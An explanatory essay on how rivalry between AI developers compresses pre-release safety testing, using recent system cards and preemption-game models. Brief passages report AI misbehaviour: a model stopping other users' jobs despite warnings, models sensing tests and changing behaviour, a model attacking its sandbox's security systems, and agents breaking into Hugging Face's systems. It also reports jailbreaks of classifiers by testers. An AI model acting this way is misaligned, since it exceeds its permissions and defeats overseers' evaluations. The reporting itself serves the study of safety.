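# First-Mover Advantage and Pre-Release Safety Testing in AI Launches

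## What pre-release testing does and why a launch date is a strategic choice

Pre-release testing is how an AI developer checks, before offering a new model to users, whether the model has dangerous abilities, could be misused or behaves unreliably. The largest developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, release new general-purpose models every few months and mostly decide for themselves how long to test each one. A longer test gives staff more chances to find and repair faults, but it also gives competitors more time to launch first. Launching first may bring a *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit a firm earns from launching before a rival rather than from having a better product. *Compression* occurs when the prospect of losing that profit leads a developer to test for less time, or to test fewer things, than it would have without a rival.

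### From trained model to launch

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is a well-documented example. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, is more than 300 pages long.

Much of the early testing was automated. Anthropic's staff tested snapshots, which are copies of the model from successive points in its training, and a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. They included this version because a refusal can hide an ability. In one test of hacking skill, they turned off all safeguards and asked the model to turn crashes from the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's best generally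 available model.

Other questions required human testers. To see how much the model could help someone plan a biological attack, Anthropic assembled five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. Outside specialists graded the teams' plans, all of which had critical gaps. Internal and external experts also did *red-teaming*, in which they deliberately tried to get the model to behave harmfully.

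Whether such results delay a launch depends on the developer's *safety framework*, a published policy on which test results require safeguards, delay or no release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers commonly add safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold of ability, then test how well the safeguards work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The frameworks leave much to judgement. Anthropic, for example, placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk but still chose to add new cyber safeguards. Some frameworks also leave the timing of tests open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for evaluation frequency because its framework set no schedule for repeating tests.

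The main new safeguards for Fable 5 were classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests. For cybersecurity, one program monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 on most interfaces.

Safeguards also need testing, so another round of red-teaming targeted the classifiers. Anthropic opened a bug bounty, which rewards anyone who finds a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The public half, which used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Contestants found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks, but none that worked generally. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Fable 5 itself and got further. Its staff found a jailbreak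 for single questions about hacking within a few hours, and after about two more days they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. The institute called these "interim results from a compressed testing window" and was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

The launch was a *staged release*, in which selected users get access first and the public later. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic noted that its safety framework had not required it to hold that model back. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to approved partners. Three days later, it suspended access to both new models after a US government export-control directive.

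### Which steps need calendar time

A developer can shorten much of this testing by spending money. Automated tests can run in parallel on more computers, and a bug bounty buys hundreds of hours of work from outside testers in a few days. Developers can also automate attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, other AI models wrote many of the hostile prompts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's staff also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old vulnerabilities were still fixed.

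Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a limit to this approach that the company found in February 2026. Before letting employees use an early version widely, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. In one case, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation job, and it also stopped everyone else's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions.

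According to Anthropic, the worst behaviours were rare, so finding them took a very large number of sessions. More money can help with that by buying more computing power. But the automated auditor was also poor at imitating very long working sessions, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks that a whole company gives a model. Money can't fix those two problems, because long sessions and varied tasks arise in real use, which takes days and weeks. Six weeks passed between the first internal release and the system card, and Anthropic changed how it trained the model several times in that period.

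Trials with human subjects are slow as well. Anthropic saved time by running its red-teaming and its uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people do something dangerous) on an earlier snapshot while training continued. The tested model is therefore not quite the same as the released one. For Fable 5, the company did not directly compare the two versions but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. Attack testing of the finished safeguards, however, cannot start until they are built.

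The shortage of time affects outside evaluators most. Their *testing window* runs from their first access to a near-final model until its release. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using tools they already have. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them and repeat the ones that failed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but actual windows have often been much shorter.

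Deeper access and more staff can partly substitute for a longer testing window. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, so that they need fewer samples to get a reliable result. However, evaluators usually need more time to make use of deeper access, which offsets some of the time saved. Their case for long windows also assumes a constant number of staff, so a longer window always means more hours of expert work. Part of the benefit they attribute to time therefore comes from extra labour, which a developer could pay for. But some of the benefit comes from time itself. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its expensive experiments. Even that took several weeks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*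 (2025), and the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a developer choosing to wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. It also reports that, after OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused some training for two weeks. By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

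These figures compare two different models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay. OpenAI credits part of it to research that had been under way for much longer. But the delay gave the company time to add protections and test them before the public had access. Mistakes in the tests can also take time to find. OpenAI corrected some published health results 19 days after Astra's launch because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

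But each week of waiting also delays sales and leaves the model closer to being outdated when it launches. Anthropic's next-best model was Claude Opus 4.6 when the company described Mythos Preview in April, and Opus 4.8 nine weeks later, when Fable 5 came out. When models are replaced this quickly, each month of testing takes up a noticeable part of a model's useful life.

However, a developer in a hurry doesn't have to save all of its time by cutting testing. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the company wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad. So it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to an older model and put off the slower work of training the classifiers to distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. This made the product less useful to users, though the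 safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The remaining drawback of waiting is that a rival may launch in the meantime. How likely that is depends on the rival's decisions, which makes a launch date a strategic choice.

### The launch date as a game

Suppose two ice-cream vans set out for the same beach, where visitors will spend $200. If both drivers keep to the speed limit, they arrive together and take $100 each. If only one speeds, that driver arrives first and takes $140, leaving $60 for the other. Speeding costs $10 in extra fuel.

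Each driver earns more by speeding, whatever the other does. If the other van keeps to the limit, speeding earns $130 instead of $100. If the other van speeds, speeding earns $90 instead of $60. So both speed, arrive together, and earn $90 each, when they could have earned $100 each by keeping to the limit.

Economists call this a *game* because each party's earnings depend on the other's choice as well as its own. Both drivers speeding is the *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also a *race to the bottom*, because both would earn more if both slowed down. The outcome depends on the leader's share, *k*, which is how much the first van keeps. Here *k* is 0.7. If it were below 0.55, the extra takings would not cover the fuel, and both drivers would earn more by keeping to the limit.

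People crossing the road could also be injured. The drivers leave this risk out of their calculations, and if they would not have to pay for the injuries, the risk is an *external harm*.

For an AI developer, speeding corresponds to a shorter test, and fuel corresponds to the firm's own losses from faults it missed. *Preemption* means launching earlier than one would like so that a rival does not launch first. Economists have formal models of it in which firms choose launch dates as well as speeds.

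### Three reasons for a short test

A short test doesn't prove that a rival was to blame. Take a developer deciding whether to test for one more week. Let *B* be the losses of its own that it expects to avoid by finding faults in that week, such as lawsuits and damage to its name. Let *C* be what the week would cost even with no rival about, in postponed sales and an older model. Let *r* be the chance that a rival launches during the week, and *A* the first-mover advantage that the developer would then forfeit. It waits if

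*B* > *C* + *rA*.

The term *rA* represents fear of a rival. It causes compression when *B* is larger than *C* but smaller than *C* + *rA*, because a developer that would keep testing if it were alone in the market stops when it has a rival. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a risk briefing, describes developers as facing this trade-off between speed to market and thorough testing.

External harm also shortens tests because the formula leaves it out, so even a monopolist would stop testing too soon. The people at risk may have no dealings with the developer. Miriam Vogel, the head of EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that use the models. Bad publicity adds some of this harm to *B*, but hardly all of it.

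A test can also be exhausted, meaning that testers have stopped finding anything new. Running it for another week protects nobody, so ending it is sensible whether or not the developer has a rival. Anthropic left Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark, out of its work on Mythos 5 because recent models all score too high on it to be distinguished. OpenAI retired two older tests for the same reason before Astra's launch.

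An exhausted test is weak evidence that a model is safe, though. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release published by AAP, warned that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

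Each cause has a different remedy. Making developers pay for the damage they cause raises *B*, which helps with harm they would otherwise not pay for, even when there is only one firm. An agreement between rivals to wait lowers *r* but doesn't address harm that neither of them pays for. If a test has already found all it can, the remedy is a better test, because running the old one for more weeks would waste time.

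Outsiders often can't tell which cause was at work. The UK institute was still making progress against Fable 5's safeguards on launch day, so at least that test was not exhausted. The institute described a "compressed testing window", which means the window was short but doesn't explain why. Anthropic reasoned that probably no safeguard can stop every jailbreak, and it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A company with no competitors could have reasoned the same way and been just as eager to start selling. To attribute the launch date to rivalry, one would need to know when Anthropic would have released Fable 5 if no other developer had been close behind, and a system card doesn't include that date.

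## How fear of a rival pulls a launch date forward

Economists can model when a firm would launch without rivals, then add a rival and see how far the date moves. The standard tool is the preemption game from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), in which two identical firms decide when to adopt a new production technology whose price falls over time. An AI developer faces a similar choice, except that waiting gives it a better AI model rather than a lower price.

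### Working backwards from the follower

The leader's adoption date is easier to work out by starting with the follower. Once its rival has adopted the technology, the follower can no longer gain a lead, so it adopts when waiting another month would lose it more profit than it would save from the falling price. This date, *T*₂, is the same however early the leader moved.

Both firms can foresee this, so each can work out three payoffs for any earlier date *t*, which Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, labels as follows:

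- *L*(*t*) is what the leader earns if it adopts at *t* and its rival follows at *T*₂.
- *F*(*t*) is what the follower earns in the same case.
- *M*(*t*) is what each firm earns if both adopt at *t*.

At first the technology is so expensive that following pays better than leading. As the price falls, the leader's payoff, *L*(*t*), rises and overtakes the follower's, *F*(*t*), on a date *T*₁. *L*(*t*) then climbs to a peak and stays above *F*(*t*) until *T*₂.

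Each firm would prefer to lead on the date when *L*(*t*) peaks. But if one firm plans to, the other can adopt a day earlier and take the lead at almost the same price. The first firm would then do better to adopt a day before that. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this literature, Hoppe (2002) follows this reasoning back to *T*₁, where it stops because leading pays no more than following. One firm adopts at *T*₁ and the other waits until *T*₂. Either firm is equally likely to lead.

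The leader still earns extra profit between *T*₁ and *T*₂, while it alone has the technology. But it adopted when the technology was too expensive, and the extra cost cancels the whole gain. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that extra cost would be launching a worse or less tested model.

Before *T*₂, joint adoption is the worst outcome, because both firms pay the high early price and neither gets a lead, so they don't both adopt at *T*₁. Steg studied versions of the game in which firms can act only at fixed moments, such as once a day. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm adopts with a certain probability at each moment. As the moments get closer together, the probability at *T*₁ shrinks towards zero, so the firms almost never adopt at the same moment. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, use a common shortcut in which chance picks one firm if both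 choose the same moment, and the other may reconsider.

### Why binding dates protect the lead

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, had earlier studied the same choice, but assumed that both firms fix their dates at the start and cannot change them. One firm still adopts early and the other late, but in this case the early adopter keeps its advantage.

The two models differ in what a firm does after its rival has beaten it. Suppose firm A plans to adopt in June, and firm B considers going in May. Under Reinganum's rule, A adopts in June regardless, so B would lead for only a month, which isn't worth the higher price. Under Fudenberg and Tirole's rule, A responds by putting off adoption until *T*₂, which might be December, so B would lead for seven months. Jumping ahead is profitable for B because A is free to change its plans.

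Reinganum's rule also applies to firms that cannot see each other's moves until it is too late to respond. Fudenberg and Tirole's version fits AI developers better, because they see a rival's launch at once and can move their own dates, as OpenAI did when it held back Astra for several weeks.

Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception in which both firms can wait without committing to it in advance. If the gain from preemption is small enough, the two can adopt together at a late date. After *T*₂, a firm that adopts first gains no lead because its rival follows immediately. Before *T*₂, even the best possible lead is worth less than adopting together later. So neither firm has a reason to move first if it expects the other to wait.

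### A worked example in months

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint, applies the preemption game to AI. With Qi's functions and two illustrative rates, a launch after *t* months of development is worth

*V*(*t*) = e^(−0.05*t*) × (1 − e^(−0.3*t*)).

The first factor falls by about 5% for each month of delay. The second is the model's quality, which rises quickly, then more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. A firm without rivals launches when quality growth has slowed to 5% a month, because after that, waiting loses more value than the improvement adds. This happens at ln(7)/0.3, or about 6.5 months, when quality is 86% of the ceiling and the launch is worth 0.620.

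Now add an identical rival. The leader earns a share *k* of the value of its own launch, and the follower earns 1 − *k* of the value of its own. The follower has nobody left to beat, so it takes the full 6.5 months. The first launch therefore comes on the date when

*kV*(*t*) = (1 − *k*)*V*(6.5).

When *k* = 0.6, the follower's payoff is 0.4 × 0.620 = 0.248. Leading at 6.5 months would yield 0.372, so each firm wants to launch just before the other. They stop moving their launches earlier only at about 2.0 months, when leading also yields 0.248. The table gives the results for other values of *k*. In the first row, where there is no first-mover advantage, both firms launch on the solo date and share the market equally.

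| Leader's share, *k* | First launch (months) | Quality at first launch | Each firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.5 | 86% | 0.310 |
| 0.51 | 4.6 | 75% | 0.304 |
| 0.55 | 2.95 | 59% | 0.279 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 46% | 0.248 |
| 0.70 | 1.1 | 28% | 0.186 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 16% | 0.124 |

Even a tiny advantage moves the launch date a long way. At *k* = 0.51, the leader gives up almost two months of development to win 51% of the market instead of 49%. Such a small gain is enough because the value of a launch changes very little around the best date. Launching one month early lowers that value by only 1%, and launching two months early lowers it by less than 5%.

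The prize for launching first is also larger than it looks, because a firm that holds back becomes the follower instead of getting an equal share. At *k* = 0.55, the leader gets 55% and the follower gets 45%. To avoid following, a firm would sacrifice up to 18% of the value of its launch. The curve is so flat that the firm could launch about three and a half months earlier before losing that much.

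Patience delays a launch much less when a firm has a rival. If each month of delay reduces the payoff by 1% instead of 5%, a firm without rivals waits 11.4 months instead of 6.5. With a rival and *k* = 0.6, the first launch moves only from 2.0 months to 3.0. In Qi's own illustration, which uses *k* = 0.7 and different rates, a rival also brings the launch forward, from 2.40 units of time for a single firm to 0.38 for two.

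The early launch also affects other people. Qi assumes that external harm equals the square of the model's shortfall from perfect quality. On that assumption, a model launched at 2.0 months does about 14 times as much harm as one launched at 6.5 months. The exact multiple depends on this function, which is not based on data.

### Why the two firms don't launch together

Qi mistakenly states that both firms launch on the early date. A joint launch on that date is not an equilibrium, because each firm would do better to let its rival go first and launch later. At *k* = 0.6, two firms that launch together at 2.0 months share a value of 0.413, so each gets 0.207. A firm that let its rival go first and waited until 6.5 months would get 0.248.

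The same is true for any *k* above one half. On the early date, leading and following each yield *kV*(*t*), while a joint launch yields only half of *V*(*t*). Qi's equation for the date assumes that the follower waits for the solo date. The correct outcome is the one Fudenberg and Tirole found, in which one firm leads and the other waits.

The corrected model implies that only the leader hurries its testing, while the follower takes as long as it would have taken alone. In the ice-cream example, both vans speed. Both firms still earn less than the 0.310 they would get by waiting and sharing the market equally. But they can't rely on each other to wait, because a firm that launched just before the agreed date would earn 0.372. Fudenberg and Tirole's late joint adoption is impossible in Qi's model, however small the first-mover advantage, because a lead of one minute wins the same share as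 a lead of four months.

Qi also uses the joint launch to explain why AI releases cluster, citing the models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2025. The corrected two-firm model predicts a gap of more than four months at *k* = 0.6, so it can't explain a cluster. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler offer a better explanation in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. With several firms, the race among the later ones can be so intense that the earlier ones lose their reason to preempt, and two or more firms then move at the same time.

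### What the example leaves out

The months in the example cover all development, including training, so launching at 2.0 months instead of 6.5 does not mean that the developer cuts testing by four and a half months. It might save some of that time by shortening training or releasing a product with fewer features. The example supports a claim about launch dates, but showing how much of the lost time comes out of testing requires separate evidence.

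Qi also assumes that a model's quality stays the same after launch. In practice, developers repair and update models that are already on sale. A firm that can start selling and finish the work later loses less by launching early, so it would probably launch even sooner. The public would use the unfinished model in the meantime.

The treatment of market share is even cruder. The leader gets a share *k* of the market from its first day, although it has no competitor until the follower launches. If it had the whole market during those months, leading would be worth more and the first launch would come earlier. On the other hand, at *k* = 0.6 the follower launches a model of almost twice the quality but wins no extra customers. If better quality won customers, *k* would fall as the follower improved its model, and there would be less reason to hurry.

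Each firm in the example launches only once, whereas the largest AI developers launch every few months and a firm that loses one race can soon enter another. The firms are also equally fast, and both know exactly how quality will improve, so testing never produces an unexpected result. Given these simplifications, the table is useful for seeing how strongly the launch date responds to *k*, but not for forecasting how many months a particular developer would cut.

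### Not knowing how ready the rival is

Developers usually keep their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms in this position. Each works on an innovation that improves in jumps of random size at random times, and each can stop at any moment and patent what it has. The firm that stops first gets the better payoff, and all a firm knows about its rival is that the rival hasn't stopped yet.

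In the model's equilibrium, a firm stops once its innovation passes a threshold of value that falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so the firm can hold out for a more valuable innovation. Later, the rival has probably had some successes and may be close to stopping, even if it has long been silent. The firm grows more afraid of losing and becomes willing to settle for a less valuable innovation.

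Secrecy still slows the race. If both firms can see each other's progress, each knows when the other is close to stopping and wants to stop just before, which pushes both to stop sooner. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the standard drops immediately to the low level that secretive firms reach only in the long run, and the race is shorter on average. But secretive firms stop sooner than a team that shared its profits would, at least when each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation.

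Doubt about a rival's ability has a similar effect. Hoppe describes a 1992 model by Hendricks in which firms are unsure whether their rival can innovate. The first adoption comes later than in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, and competition no longer uses up the whole gain from being first.

The dates in the table are based on the assumption that both firms know everything, so they are probably too early for developers that keep their progress secret. A credible leak about a rival's coming launch would remove some of that secrecy and could shorten testing even if the rival's plans had not changed.

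### How people behave in a preemption game

These results assume that firms reason perfectly, which people often don't. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) tested a version of the theory in a laboratory. An earlier version of the paper (2008) gives the design and the figures.

The subjects were 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each watched the value of an investment move randomly on a screen, with a tendency to rise. Subjects could press a key to invest, earning the current value minus a private cost of 50 to 80 points. Waiting usually meant a higher value, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Subjects played 10 rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three that changed every round, then 10 more alone. In the groups, only the first to invest earned anything.

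Half of the subjects played under conditions that made waiting more worthwhile. In theory, a subject with a cost of 60 who plays alone should wait until the value reaches 108 under those conditions, and 90 under the others. With two rivals, the same subject should invest when the value reaches just under 67 in both cases.

Subjects hurried when they had rivals. The median value at which they invested was about 80 or 87 when they played alone, depending on the conditions, and 66 or 67 in groups. As in the worked example, rewards for patience made a clear difference only when subjects played alone. The analysis concentrates on the first solo block and the group rounds, but the final solo block gave broadly similar results to the first, so it is unlikely that subjects hurried in groups merely because they had had more practice.

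The investor with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. In AI, the developer with the least to lose by launching early might be the one with the most efficient testers, or the one that worries least about faults.

The theory did less well on details. It predicts that people with higher costs will accept smaller profit margins, but subjects seemed to aim for roughly the same margin whatever their cost. Their strategies also didn't stabilize. They started with margins of 7 or 8 points and cut them by about 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, hurrying more with experience.

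The experiment is good evidence that people give up much of the value of waiting when they might lose everything to a rival. But the winner took the whole prize (*k* = 1), so the experiment can't confirm that an advantage as small as 0.55 would have a large effect. The subjects also had no reputation or customers to protect.

Evidence from industry is mixed. Hoppe cites a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers, which were adopting a new kind of printing press in the 1960s. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new press, which is consistent with fear of a rival speeding up adoption. Karshenas and Stoneman, also reviewed by Hoppe, looked for similar effects among British firms that adopted computer-controlled machine tools, but found little evidence that a firm's place in the order of adoption affected when it bought the tools.

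## When firms launch before testing is finished

A real safety test can have an unexpected result, unlike the testing in Qi's model. It may find nothing, or a fault so serious that the firm should not launch at all. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the choice between finishing such a test and launching without it.

### The choice between launching and testing

Two equal firms each have a finished AI model and two periods in which to sell it. In the first period, a firm can either rush, which means launching at once without a test, or spend the period testing. A firm that tests can launch in the second period if it finds nothing wrong. Six quantities determine what each firm earns:

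- λ is the chance that a firm's model is unsafe.
- *L* is what the firm itself pays if it launches an unsafe model.
- β is the chance that a test catches the fault in an unsafe model. A safe model always passes.
- ρ measures correlated risk, the tendency of rival models to be safe or unsafe together. At 0 the two risks are independent, and at 1 the models are either both safe or both unsafe.
- δ is the weight of second-period profits compared with first-period profits.
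- *k* is the leader's share of the second-period market once the follower has entered.

A safe model earns 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. If two firms launch together, each takes half the market and loses only half of *L* if its model is unsafe. An unsafe model does its damage in the period it goes on sale. Everyone then knows it is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it.

A firm that launches alone without a test can therefore expect to earn

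*Es* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*

in the first period. If *Es* is positive, waiting doesn't pay even for two firms that cooperate. Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases in which *Es* is negative, so that rushing loses money at first.

In return, a firm that rushes may get a larger share of the market later. Suppose that tests are perfect (β = 1). Every unsafe model is then off the market by the second period, whether a test or a launch exposed it. Rushing only changes how two safe models divide the market. One firm's model is safe with probability 1 − λ, and if it is, the rival's is safe with probability 1 − λ + ρλ. A firm that rushes while its rival tests gets *k* instead of one half, so its gain from preemption is

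*Ep* = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − 1/2).

If the rival rushes, a firm can protect the same amount by rushing too, because it keeps half the market instead of falling to 1 − *k*.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that λ = 0.3, *L* = 3, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1, and that tests are perfect. Then *Es* is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and *Ep* is 0.595 × (*k* − 0.5).

If the rival tests, rushing costs a firm 0.2 and is worthwhile only if *k* is above about 0.84. If the rival rushes, the two firms share the first-period loss, so rushing costs only 0.1 and is worthwhile if *k* is above about 0.67. The table shows what a firm earns over both periods.

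| The firm | Its rival | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 0.4025 | 0.4025 | 0.4025 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.3025 | 0.3025 | 0.3025 |
| Rushes | Tests | 0.2620 | 0.3810 | 0.4405 |
| Tests | Rushes | 0.3430 | 0.2240 | 0.1645 |

When *k* is below 0.67, each firm does best by testing, whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.84, each firm does best by copying its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both firms test and one where both rush. Above 0.84, each firm does best by rushing, whatever its rival does.

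In Qi's model, by contrast, even a tiny first-mover advantage brought the first launch well forward. The results differ because a firm in this example must either run the whole test or skip it. A real developer can drop just the last week of testing, and a smaller advantage is enough to justify that because the developer gives up much less. The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.84 therefore apply to skipping a test entirely, and a weaker advantage could still lead a firm to shorten one.

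The result is also sensitive to the risk, λ. At *k* = 0.9, raising λ from 0.30 to 0.36 makes testing the best choice whatever the rival does. Below 0.25, *Es* is positive and the firms do not want to wait. Fear of a rival matters in the narrow range between, where a firm expects to lose slightly from an untested launch. That fear would not persuade a firm to launch if it expected the model to ruin the company. But *L* leaves out external harm, so the public's expected loss from the same launch may be very large. Public rules can raise *L*, and Choi and colleagues give a formula for how much they should raise it.

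### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

At *k* = 0.9, the firms are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, as the ice-cream drivers were. Each does best by acting selfishly, but this leaves both worse off. Rushing earns a firm 0.4405 instead of 0.4025 if its rival tests, and 0.3025 instead of 0.1645 if its rival rushes. So both rush, and each earns 0.10 less than if both had tested. Trusting the rival to test doesn't solve the problem, because a firm certain that its rival would test would still earn more by rushing.

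At *k* = 0.8, a firm that rushes while its rival tests earns 0.381, less than the 0.4025 it would earn by testing too. Neither firm therefore wants to rush first, but each would rush if the other did, since a firm that tests while its rival rushes earns only 0.224. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Choi and colleagues describe the bad outcome, in which both firms rush, as a race driven by "fear of missing out".

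At *k* = 0.8, a firm in this position should test only if it puts the chance that its rival will rush below about 22%, whereas at *k* = 0.7 it can tolerate a chance of up to 81%. A larger first-mover advantage therefore makes joint testing more fragile, even within the range where it is an equilibrium for both firms to test.

The two situations need different remedies. When the problem is trust, good evidence that the rival is still testing may be enough, because each firm already prefers to test if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for rushing or a smaller *k*. Whether *k* is near 0.8 in AI is an empirical question.

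The trust problem in this model depends on how a firm's losses from harm vary with its market share. A firm loses little by joining a race because, with half the market, it bears only half of *L*. If it bore all of *L* regardless of its market share, it would lose about 0.15 by joining a rival's rush, and at *k* = 0.8 both firms would test. Compensation claims may well grow with the number of users, but damage to a firm's reputation may not shrink much when a rival shares the market.

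In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar trust problem without that assumption. In their game, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI capabilities, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain restraint. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium. In between, both restraint and racing are equilibria. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it raced. It would therefore race against that rival, even though both firms would earn more if both held back.

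Discussions of AI races often assume a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this assumption central to the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence, and argues against it. The worked example supports some caution about the assumption. Two firms that rush may or may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, and an observer can't tell without estimating what each would have earned if both had tested.

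### Why similar models make a race more likely

A lead benefits a firm only if its rival eventually enters the market. If the rival's model is unsafe, a perfect test keeps it out, and the firm has the second period to itself whether or not it rushed. Rushing benefits the firm when both models are safe, which is more likely when their risks are correlated. In the worked example, the chance that both are safe is 49% if the risks are independent, 59.5% at ρ = 0.5, and 70% if the models are always either both safe or both unsafe.

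The value of *k* at which the trust problem begins therefore falls from about 0.70 with independent risks to 0.64 with perfectly correlated risks, and the threshold for the prisoner's dilemma falls from 0.91 to 0.79. So at *k* = 0.8, making the two models more alike could turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

Rival models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors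 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the questions may have leaked into the training data.

These figures describe wrong answers, whereas ρ concerns faults serious enough that a firm should withdraw its model, so none of them is an estimate of ρ. Two models might give the same wrong answer in a history quiz and still have different security weaknesses. The measurements also depend on the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than a simple calculation predicts, even if they are unrelated. The evidence makes independent risks look unlikely, but it doesn't show how far above zero ρ is.

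### Why better tests don't always help

An imperfect test makes rushing more attractive, because it may miss a fault that a launch would certainly reveal. A firm that tests and finds no fault may still lose *L* one period later. In the worked example, two firms that both test earn 0.4025 each if the test is perfect, 0.326 if it catches 90% of faults and 0.255 if it catches 80%. Two firms that both rush earn 0.3025 each, however good the test is.

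When the test catches 80% of faults, both firms earn more if they both rush than if they both test. They rush at *k* = 0.9, but this is not a race to the bottom, because an agreement to wait would leave both worse off. With a test that catches 90%, they would earn more if both waited, but each still does best by rushing. The better test therefore creates a race to the bottom, even though neither firm uses it and their launch dates don't change.

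At *k* = 0.8, a better test can change what the firms do only if it catches more than about 97% of faults. Even then, a firm does best to test only if it trusts its rival to test too. At *k* = 0.6, whatever the rival does, rushing is the best choice if the test catches fewer than about 80% of faults, and testing is the best choice if it catches more than about 94%. Better tests are therefore most useful where the first-mover advantage is already modest.

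These calculations concern the test's accuracy and hold its length fixed at one period. A faster test would help in a different way, because if a firm could get the same information in a week, rivals would have less time to take the lead.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

The same model can produce the opposite problem, in which firms hold back so that a rival will take the risk for them. If the two firms' AI models are very similar, a firm that waits learns from its rival's launch whether its own AI model is safe. It loses some market share but avoids *L*.

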